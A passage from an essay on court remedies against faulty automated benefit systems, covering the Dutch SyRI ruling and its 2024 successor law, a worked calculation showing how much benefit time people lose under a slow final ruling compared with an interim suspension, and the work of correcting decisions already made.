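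But the ruling affected only that system. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law that lets public bodies and some private companies combine data to investigate fraud and serious crime. Critics call it "Super SyRI". It may contain better safeguards, but opponents would have to bring another case to find out whether those safeguards are sufficient.

The time a court takes can matter as much as its final decision. Suppose software wrongly cuts the benefits of 10,000 people, a tenth of them appeal, and 80 per cent of those who appeal have their benefits restored after three months. The other 9,200 go without until a court strikes the system down three years after the cuts. In total, people lose 333,600 months of benefits (800 × 3 + 9,200 × 36). If the court instead suspends the cuts for everyone after three months, while it considers the case, they lose 30,000. A temporary order can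 be expensive if the government turns out to be right, since it may not recover the extra payments, but the government can bear that cost more easily than a household can bear the loss of its benefits.

An order to stop using a system also doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. The agency would have to find everyone affected, including those who never complained, and send corrections to every organization that received the results. For the woman with the wrong wage record, it would also have to ask the credit agency to delete its record of a missed rent payment, even though that record was accurate.
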